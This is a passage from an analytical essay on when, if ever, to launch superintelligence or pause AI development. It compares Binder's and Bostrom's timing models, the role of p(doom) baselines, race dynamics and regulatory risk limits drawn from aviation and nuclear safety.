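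To get a date out of this, we need to know how the transition risk changes. Suppose it falls exponentially at a rate k, and call its current level r. Over a short time q gains k × r, so its proportional growth rate is kr/(1 − r). Setting this equal to λ and solving for r shows that people should launch once the transition risk has fallen to

λ/(k + λ).

With λ at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, and k at 10% a year, this threshold is about 1%. If the transition risk starts at 10%, it takes about 23 years to fall that far, and if it starts at 20%, about 30 years. Waiting raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 90% to 97% in the first case and from 80% to 96% in the second.

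If k is only 0.1% a year, the threshold is 50%, and people should launch immediately in both cases. If they started with a transition risk of 10% and waited 23 years anyway, that risk would fall only to 9.8%, while the background risk would add up to more than 2%. Their chance of survival would drop from 90% to 88%.

In these examples, the rate of safety progress determines whether to wait, and the starting risk affects only how long. At 10% progress a year, doubling the starting risk adds just seven years to the wait. A low enough starting risk can also determine whether to wait, since someone who put it at 0.5% would launch today at either rate. Even then, the decision depends on the risk of launching today rather than on the person's p(doom).

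People disagree widely about k because they disagree about what researchers could achieve during a pause. The value of λ is uncertain too. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from natural disasters is below 1 in 870,000. If that were the only background risk, someone with a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress a year should wait almost a century. If the spread of nearly superintelligent AI raised the background risk to 1% a year, the threshold would be 9% and the best delay about eight years.

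Binder's model also implies that if safety research makes no progress, k is zero and the threshold is 100%, so people should launch at once even if the launch is 99% likely to kill everyone. This follows from the assumption that the background risk never falls. A constant yearly risk would eventually wipe out humanity, so a 1% chance of escaping it is better than none. Anyone who thinks people could make the world safe without superintelligence should reject both the assumption and the advice.

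In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly risk changes as technology advances. If risk depends only on the level of technology, humanity can survive in the long run only if more advanced technology eventually makes the world much safer. Faster progress then helps, because people spend less time at the dangerous levels in between. A richer society will also pay more for safety. They conclude that concern for long-term survival should typically lead people to speed up technology.

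This is a weaker argument against pausing AI than it may appear, because it concerns accelerating all technologies together, including safety, whereas a pause would hold back AI while alignment research continued. In one of their examples, protective measures improve with time and don't depend on the technology being accelerated, so speeding up that technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. They also find that, for transition risk considered separately, the effect of acceleration is ambiguous without a policy response. For example, if each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner makes no difference.

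The economist Charles Jones models how long to run a risky AI instead of how long to delay it. In the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma*, people can switch on an AI that brings unusually fast growth and a yearly risk of extinction, and they must choose how long to leave it running. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people who are already rich. It also changes greatly if the AI can save lives as well as raise incomes, and Bostrom bases his own models on the benefit of saving lives.

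### Forty years or 1,400

Binder's model maximises the chance that humanity survives, whereas Bostrom's maximises the life expectancy of people alive now. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's today, which would give them about 1,400 years. In his model, a catastrophe means that the launch immediately kills everyone.

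If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit depends on what medicine could achieve. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

Bostrom thinks that people who compare superintelligence to Russian roulette have chosen the wrong analogy. He prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Refusing it isn't safe, because the disease will kill the patient anyway, and about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. The patient may still do well to wait if surgeons are getting better, so Bostrom next allows the launch date to vary. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for various starting risks and rates of safety progress, including these:

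| Yearly fall in transition risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
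| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the 80% column, the best delay rises from zero to about 14 years as safety progress gets faster, then falls to less than two. Binder's formula helps explain this, because Bostrom's model has nearly the same structure, with ordinary deaths in place of background risk. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so people should launch when the transition risk falls to roughly 2.5%/(k + 2.5%). (The exact threshold is slightly lower because the years people live before the launch also count.) The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes the threshold so high that most starting risks are already below it, while very fast progress soon brings the risk down to even a low threshold.

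The formula also shows that people who agree on the risk of launching at every possible date can still disagree by decades about when to launch, depending on whose interests they count. Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Binder's rule, with a background risk of 0.1%, gives a wait of about 30 years, until the transition risk is around 1%. Bostrom's gives a wait of eight months, until the risk is about 19%.

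Bostrom's short delays also depend on a simplification, a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death. That rate gives the right life expectancy, but among 8 billion people it would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, while his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. Most people alive today are fairly young, and their deaths are decades away, so fewer of them would die during a delay of a few years than the model assumes. If the death rate among people alive today averaged 1% a year over the next decade, the threshold in the 20% case would be about 8%, and the best delay would be between eight and nine years instead of eight months.

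Bostrom tries several other changes, which partly offset one another. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year raises it to 29 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. If people also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. If they are also cautious, in the sense that an extra year matters less to someone who already has many, it is 4.4 years, and the launch then has a 48% chance of killing everyone.

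### Racing first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety research to progress moderately until companies can build AI capable enough to launch as superintelligence, then rapidly once researchers can test the actual system and use its abilities in their work. He expects progress to slow again after a year or so, when researchers have solved the easiest problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the AI system is five years away, and the transition risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20% and people can choose how fast to develop the system, Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build it immediately and then wait 1.3 years before launching it.

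This plan combines a race and a pause, and it could not be inferred from a person's p(doom). One reader called it the "Tokyo Drift strategy", after the street-racing film, likening it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last moment. The plan makes sense only if the burst of safety progress happens and people stop once they have the system. The rates are Bostrom's illustrations, not measurements.

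### Counting future generations

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future, for later work. The restriction matters because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay mostly harms people alive today.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used one of its footnotes to show how much the restriction leaves out. The footnote allows the risk to stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills, so the go/no-go model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certainty that 97% of people die. The commenter argued that most people would find the second deal monstrous, but that the first is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because under the second, 240 million of 8 billion people would survive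 and could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model was meant to show only that launching at a risk below 97% raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match.

The same commenter reran the basic timing model assuming people would give up some of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, giving up a tenth would reduce their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and lengthen the delay from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay would lower the transition risk from 19% to about 6%. In every case in Bostrom's table, giving up a tenth lengthened the delay to at least four years, and giving up half lengthened it to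 at least 28.

A long delay takes little life expectancy from existing people, because life expectancy changes slowly near its maximum. Around the launch date that is best for them, the extra deaths from waiting almost cancel out the lives saved by a safer launch. For future generations, those deaths do not cancel out the benefit of a safer launch, because nearly all the value is in avoiding extinction. Even a modest concern for people not yet born can therefore add a decade to Bostrom's short delays.

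Other critics thought Bostrom had misjudged what existing people want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that they do, but replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that AI could help people understand a world that they already mostly don't understand. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

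Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to making the person-affecting view so central. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he doesn't consider the view correct as it stands, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He replied to Habryka that it can be worth working out the implications of various theoretical positions, and that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that governments put less weight on future people, but said this was very different from not caring about extinction as long as everyone now alive stays happy.

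Habryka has the stronger argument about policy. Governments may neglect future generations, but by the commenter's figures, they need to care only a little about them to prefer a much longer delay. Bostrom's calculation remains useful for showing what people alive today would lose from a delay, which advocates of a pause sometimes ignore.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects instead that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he expects most people to find Bostrom's gamble absurd even at a 1% risk. He also calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless-sounding results without having to defend them as advice.

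Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote it as a general argument for acceleration anyway, Bostrom called this plausible. He also told Kulveit that analysing a choice doesn't mean taking the decision away from anyone, since a patient can study the odds of an operation before deciding. This answers the charge that the calculation overrides people's wishes, but not Häggström's complaint, because with AI, some people would be deciding for everyone else.

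### Pauses that go wrong

In these models, people choose a date and the launch happens on that date. Bostrom warns that nobody has that much control over the timing, and that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The dangers he lists include development moving to less careful countries and a national security exemption pushing AI research into the military, where there is less public oversight. He also warns that companies could spend their effort on paperwork that doesn't improve safety, that the authorities enforcing a worldwide ban could become oppressive, and that a temporary ban could become permanent.

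Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he admits current leads last only a few months. A commenter replied that much of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail, and that people would lift a successful pause when they agreed it was safe to continue or that the remaining risk was worth taking.

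wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, doubts that restarting would be so easy. AI is advancing quickly because investors are pouring money into it, and they might not come back after a pause. People who wanted a delay of two years could then get one of twenty or more. Bostrom mentions a more psychological danger, which is that whenever the launch date arrives, people may think "not today" and postpone it again.

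Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should worry more about ending a pause too soon, while someone who cares mainly about people now alive should worry more about getting stuck in one. Under Binder's rule, with a background risk of 0.1% and a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 30 years. Launching 20 years too late would lower humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point, and launching 20 years too early would lower it by about four. A pause would have to last more than 220 years to be worse than launching today. In Bostrom's basic model, with almost the same risks, any pause longer than about 16 months is worse than launching today, and a 20-year pause would reduce people's life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 840.

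### Rivals

Binder and Bostrom both model a single decision-maker. Suppose a company using Binder's rule thinks a rival has a 20% chance each year of launching first. If it expects the rival's launch to be just as safe as its own would be at that moment, it has no new reason to hurry, and its threshold stays at about 1%. If it instead expects the rival's chance of success to be a tenth lower than its own (72% when its own is 80%), the rival adds two percentage points a year to the background risk, and the threshold rises to about 17%. With the same starting risk of 20%, the company's best delay then falls from 30 years to about 17 months.

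The rival may reason the same way. Each company would then be willing to launch at a 17% risk because it considers the other slightly more dangerous, and they can't both be right. If they could trust each other to wait, both would prefer to delay until the risk fell to 1%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between players who can launch their AI at any time. It finds that raising the shared risk of ruin does not lead them to wait. A player who waits may still die if the rival's AI turns out to be misaligned, and will lose its independence if the rival succeeds. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can settle into safe development if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. If the first model is right, convincing each side that AI is very dangerous won't be enough to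 stop a race. Each side will also need some assurance that the other will wait.

### Learning during the delay

Binder's rule and Bostrom's table assume that people know the transition risk from the start, but a delay would also give them time to learn how dangerous their system is. Bostrom includes this learning in a later model, where the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run an imperfect safety test each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth, and people decide after each result whether to launch or keep waiting.

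The tests improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though not always by making people more careful. In one, they lengthen the average delay from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people launch sooner after seeing good results. When tests are available, the best policy is a rule for responding to the results rather than a date chosen in advance. Such a rule helps only if the people in charge would wait after a bad result.

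Even this model assumes that people know how fast safety research will advance. Suppose they begin a pause expecting a 10% transition risk to fall by 10% a year, but after five years they find that it is falling by only 0.1% a year. If they still put the risk near 10%, then under Binder's rule they should launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. But such slow progress would also suggest that alignment is harder than they thought. If they therefore raised their estimate to 60%, then under the same rule they should wait another 180 years.

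## When the size of the baseline still matters

The optimal delays in Bostrom's analysis depended heavily on the starting risk, and the choice between pausing and carrying on can too. Someone might put the risk of extinction at 2% if AI companies carry on as they are. She can't then expect any pause to lower that risk by more than two percentage points, which limits how much she should give up for one.

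In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the spending works. Jones estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with Covid, which posed a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

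By the same arithmetic, removing a 2% risk entirely would be worth $200,000 per person. For someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, no policy could be worth more than $1,000 per person, or about 0.05% of GDP a year for two decades. Unless she gives a lot of weight to future generations, she should reject a pause that costs 1% of GDP a year, and she doesn't need to study how pauses work to decide this.

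A high ceiling doesn't support the case for a pause, because the risk can be high even if a pause would remove none of it. The ceiling also depends on the risk of carrying on, which may differ from p(doom). Ord suggested that the risk under business as usual might be twice his overall estimate, so using the overall estimate as the ceiling could make it half what it should be.

### What a baseline rules out

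A person who states only her p(doom) has not told anyone the risk of carrying on, but she has put a limit on it. Her baseline, b, is an average over policies, so the part that comes from one policy can't exceed the whole. If people follow a policy with probability w, and the risk under it is r, then w × r is at most b, and so

r ≤ b/w.

Suppose her p(doom) is 2% and she thinks a race is 80% likely. The risk in a race is then at most 2.5%, so a pause could lower it by at most 2.5 percentage points. But if she thinks a pause is only 5% likely, its risk could be as high as 40%, and if she thinks it is 2% likely or less, the formula sets no limit on its risk. Her low p(doom) therefore gives her good reason to doubt that a pause would help much, but it is almost no evidence that a pause would be safe.

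The same reasoning applies to survival. Someone with a p(doom) of 98% who thinks a race is 80% likely must put the risk of doom in a race at 97.5% or more. She can still believe that a worldwide treaty would be perfectly safe, as long as she thinks the chance of getting one is no more than 2%. An extreme pessimist who campaigns for an unlikely treaty may therefore be consistent.

"The risk if people race" can mean the risk in worlds where people do race, or the risk if people raced in every world. The limit applies to the first, and people may race only when it is safe. Suppose AI is harmless in 80% of worlds, and people race in those. In the other 20% it is dangerous, and people notice and pause. In a dangerous world, pausing leaves a 10% risk, and racing would carry a 90% risk. The baseline is then 20% of 10%, or 2%, and the risk in worlds with a race is zero. But if a law made pausing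 impossible, people would race in every world, and the risk would be 20% of 90%, or 18%.

So a p(doom) of 2% can leave out a risk of 18% that people avoid by reacting sensibly. The forecaster in this example would be wrong to cite her low p(doom) as a reason to oppose preparations for a pause, since it's low only because she expects people to pause when they need to.

### Halving the odds

The level of risk can also affect how much a policy achieves. Gloor's pause might remove one point whatever the starting level, or always a fifth of the risk. A third possibility is that a policy changes the odds, meaning the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of avoiding it. A risk of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a risk of 98% is odds of 49 to 1. A policy that halves the odds has these effects:

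| Risk without the policy | Risk with it | Points removed | Chance of survival multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 33% | 17 | 1.33 |
| 98% | 96% | 2 | 1.96 |

Odds are a natural scale if success depends on passing an unknown threshold. Suppose alignment research has to reach a certain quality to prevent a catastrophe, and the quality it will reach is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, which is shaped much like a bell curve. Raising the expected quality by a given amount then divides the odds of catastrophe by the same factor wherever the threshold lies, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree about the threshold can still agree about the factor.

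People with different baselines will still disagree about how many percentage points of risk a pause removes. By the formula for comparing two policies, a pause that halves the odds of catastrophe and does 5% as much harm as one is worthwhile only for people who put the risk without it between about 11% and 94%. Below that range, there is too little risk to remove. Above it, catastrophe is so likely even with the pause that the reduction in risk doesn't outweigh the pause's harm.

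The upper limit depends on who bears the cost. Some costs, such as lost income and the expense of enforcement, fall on people whether or not a catastrophe follows. But suppose the only cost is a delay that makes a good future worth 5% less. For the person at 98%, the pause raises the chance of a good future from 2% to nearly 4%, which far outweighs the 5% loss in its value. In that case, everyone who puts the risk above 10% should favour the pause, however pessimistic they are.

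All this assumes that the pause halves everyone's odds of doom. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible may expect five years of research to leave those odds unchanged.

### Ten times the future

In the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization*, harsimony argued for ignoring the starting level of risk. If AI is a single hard step that humanity either survives or doesn't, harsimony wrote, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% both make the expected value of the future ten times as large.

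That is right only for the second cut, which raises the chance of survival tenfold, from 1% to 10%. The first cut reduces the risk tenfold, from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of survival by only a tenth, from 90% to 99%.

Harsimony's conclusion still holds despite the mistake. Both cuts remove nine percentage points, so they add the same expected value if a future without catastrophe is worth the same in each case. Both also divide the odds of catastrophe by 11. A funder choosing between them would have no reason to prefer the second just because it multiplies the chance of survival by more.

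The assumption of a single hard step matters more than the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers the case where humanity faces a risk of extinction in every century. In the simplest version, where each century has the same value and the same risk, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, according to Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper.

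Halving this century's risk is worth the same at 20% as at 2%, although the first cut removes ten points and the second only one. At 20% a century, people who survive the present danger will probably meet another soon, so the future they can expect, counting this century, is worth five centuries. At 2% it is worth fifty. Ten percent of five and 1% of fifty are both half a century. On this model, harsimony's two cuts would no longer be equal. Cutting the risk from 10% to 1% would be worth nine tenths of a century, and cutting it from 99% to 90% only about a tenth of that.

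Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk often weakens the case for reducing it, contrary to what people tend to assume. The way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that the danger is temporary, but he considers several reasons to think so and finds none convincing. Humanity may grow wiser, for instance, but nobody has explained precisely how that would reduce the risk enough. Settling other planets would not help much against misaligned AI. The best argument, in his view, is that richer societies may spend more on safety, but the model behind it ties risk to consumption, and he thinks new technology is the more likely source.

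Someone who expects aligned superintelligence to end most other dangers has a reason, not on this list, to go back to treating AI as one hard step. In either case, the value of reducing risk depends on how high the risk is in later centuries. A person's p(doom) for AI is relevant only if she thinks the danger will keep coming back.

### Downstream of p(doom)

So far we have varied the level of risk while keeping beliefs about the policy the same. In practice the two usually change together. In the earlier example with three levels of difficulty, a pause removed far more risk when the danger in a race was 60% than when it was 2% or 98%. If we knew that someone reasoned like this and put the risk in a race at 60%, we could infer that she expects a pause to remove a lot of risk. Her figure would be good evidence about the risk difference, although a higher figure wouldn't always mean a larger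 difference.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, makes the stronger claim that his guests' policy arguments often follow from their p(doom). He accepts that the difference between 30% and 70% may not be worth arguing over, but many of his guests give figures far outside that range. One of his examples is the debate he published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended its call to prohibit superintelligence and gave a figure of over 90%. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, opposed the prohibition and gave a figure of about 0.01%.

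Shapira had asked Ball for the probability if nobody added further regulation, and Tegmark gave his own figure on the same condition. Both are therefore estimates of the risk of carrying on. Tegmark said he was actually quite optimistic, because he doesn't expect China to allow a race to build something it can't control. His baseline could be far below 90% without weakening his support for a prohibition at all. (The two also had different events in mind. Ball meant AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark meant humans losing control.)

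Ball puts the risk of carrying on so low that the ceiling alone would rule out almost any expensive measure against a takeover. But he has other reasons for opposing licensing. He thinks a licensing system could make AI less safe, partly because it would lock in today's assumptions, as he believes drug regulation has done. He also expects that established interests would use it to block useful models, and that it would make tyranny more likely. When Wiblin interviewed him, Ball thought some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within 20 years, and he took the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons seriously. Yet he held that democratic governments are meant to react to problems rather than anticipate them.

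One can test how much the baseline risk explains by changing it while keeping the rest of Ball's views fixed. Suppose licensing would halve the risk of takeover but add two percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. Licensing would then do more good than harm only if the baseline risk of takeover were above 4%. It would do far more harm than good at 0.01% and be well worth it at 90%. But if licensing would make AI less safe, as Ball thinks possible, no baseline risk would justify it. Shapira's remark holds for people who agree about what a policy would do, but Ball and Tegmark disagree about that.

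Both of Ball's positions may stem from his suspicion that the leading companies wouldn't release a model that looked capable of overthrowing the American government. If he's right, the risk is low and a law against releasing such models would add little. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, wouldn't have sold it either if they had known about the harm. Finding out how reliably companies can spot a dangerous model would do more to settle this disagreement than comparing p(doom) estimates of 0.01% and 90%.

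Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* similarly asks how hard alignment will be and which experiments could change people's minds about that. An estimate of that difficulty would be easier to use than a p(doom), which can rise for different reasons. If Tegmark's baseline rose because a treaty had become less likely, he would have no new reason to think a treaty would work, but if it rose because alignment looked harder, he would have to reconsider what every policy could achieve.

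### Limits on acceptable risk

Some people think it is wrong to expose others to more than a certain risk, whatever the benefits. They judge a policy by its level of risk, and may not care how much lower that is than the risk under the alternatives. A company that cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% has achieved a great deal by the usual formula, but by this standard it is still acting wrongly if the limit is below 10%.

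Much of the public alarm about AI reflects this way of thinking. Axios compares warnings like Hubinger's to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has accused technology companies of playing Russian roulette (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). In testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, he said he thought humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the risk from asteroids (PC Gamer, *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*).

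Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade averages more than 1% a year, which is at least a million times Russell's limit. Even Ball's 0.01%, spread evenly over a century, would be a hundred times that limit. By this standard, Hubinger and Ball don't need to agree on the size of the risk to conclude that companies should not carry on as they are.

Other industries use limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost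 of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The physicist Adrian Kent has argued for limits far stricter than Russell's. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examined claims that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance was below 1 in 50 million over ten years and called this bound safe and stringent. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a chance of 1 in 50 million meant 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste did not tolerate a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Applied consistently to the whole population, those rules would require a yearly risk of extinction far below 1 in 10^15, which is ten million times stricter than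 Russell's limit.

Kent accepts that an activity's benefits might justify a looser limit. This concession matters more for AI than for colliders, because advanced AI could save far more lives. But a limit that varies with the benefits starts to resemble the comparison of expected values that it was supposed to replace.

A limit still applies to the risk under a particular policy. Suppose the limit is 1%, the risk is 20% in a race and 0.5% under a pause, and a race is 1% likely and a pause 99%. The baseline is about 0.7%, which is within the limit, but the limit still forbids racing. If a race were 90% likely and a pause 10%, the baseline would be about 18%, and pausing would still be allowed.

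Anyone who sets a limit must also say whose risk it covers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes residual risk, the level that remains after a developer takes precautions, from marginal risk, the difference from a chosen starting point. AI companies increasingly use marginal risk but choose different starting points. A 1% limit on marginal risk would let all three companies in the earlier example go ahead, although together they raise the risk from zero to 33%.

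A limit on the total risk has the opposite problem, because it includes dangers that no AI policy can remove. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that nuclear and biological weapons may shorten humanity's expected survival by a factor of ten or a hundred compared with natural dangers alone. If so, the total would exceed Russell's limit even if nobody built another AI system. The most workable version is probably a limit on the combined risk from all AI developers, although no single company could guarantee that it would be met.

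### When every option exceeds the limit

If a reactor design fails its safety test, the company can improve the design or leave the reactor unbuilt. Koessler and her colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which a company that finds the risk too high adds safety measures and estimates the risk again before going ahead. An AI company can follow the same procedure, because it can always decline to release a model. But a government facing foreign rivals may have no acceptable alternative.

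Suppose the government's limit is again 1%, and it puts the risk of permanently losing control to AI at 30% in a race, 35% if it pauses alone and 10% under a joint slowdown. The limit forbids all three, yet the government must choose one of them or something equally risky. The limit alone would give it no reason to prefer 10% to 30%, which is absurd, so it needs a second rule for choosing among forbidden options. The obvious rule is to choose the option with the lowest risk, which means comparing the risks under each policy. A rule that requires the government to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would take a grossly disproportionate sacrifice leads to the same comparison, with extra weight on safety.

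Someone who thinks that imposing a risk is worse than failing to prevent one might want the country to pause alone, because other countries would then be responsible for most of the remaining 35% risk. This is a coherent moral alternative to comparing total risks. But to reduce its own responsibility, the government would be exposing its citizens to five extra percentage points of risk, and they could fairly object.

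Kent was reluctant to abandon strict limits just because they might be impossible to meet. He thought people should first look for specific cases where a limit can't be applied, and reconsider it if they find them. For AI, that would mean trying to create an acceptable option, for example by negotiating a joint slowdown or developing ways to verify one, before concluding that the limit is unrealistic. A government that chose the least bad of its current options might never try to create a better one.

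Limits also depend on estimates that may have little basis. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the calculated chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that it was slightly lower. Kent found no such estimate in the scientific analysis of the danger, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up. An AI company could similarly produce a risk estimate just below whatever limit it faced.

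Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies use risk limits mainly to decide which AI capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and then test for those capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. They think setting a limit in advance would make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but they warn that a limit would give the company a reason to produce low estimates. They regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set the limits.
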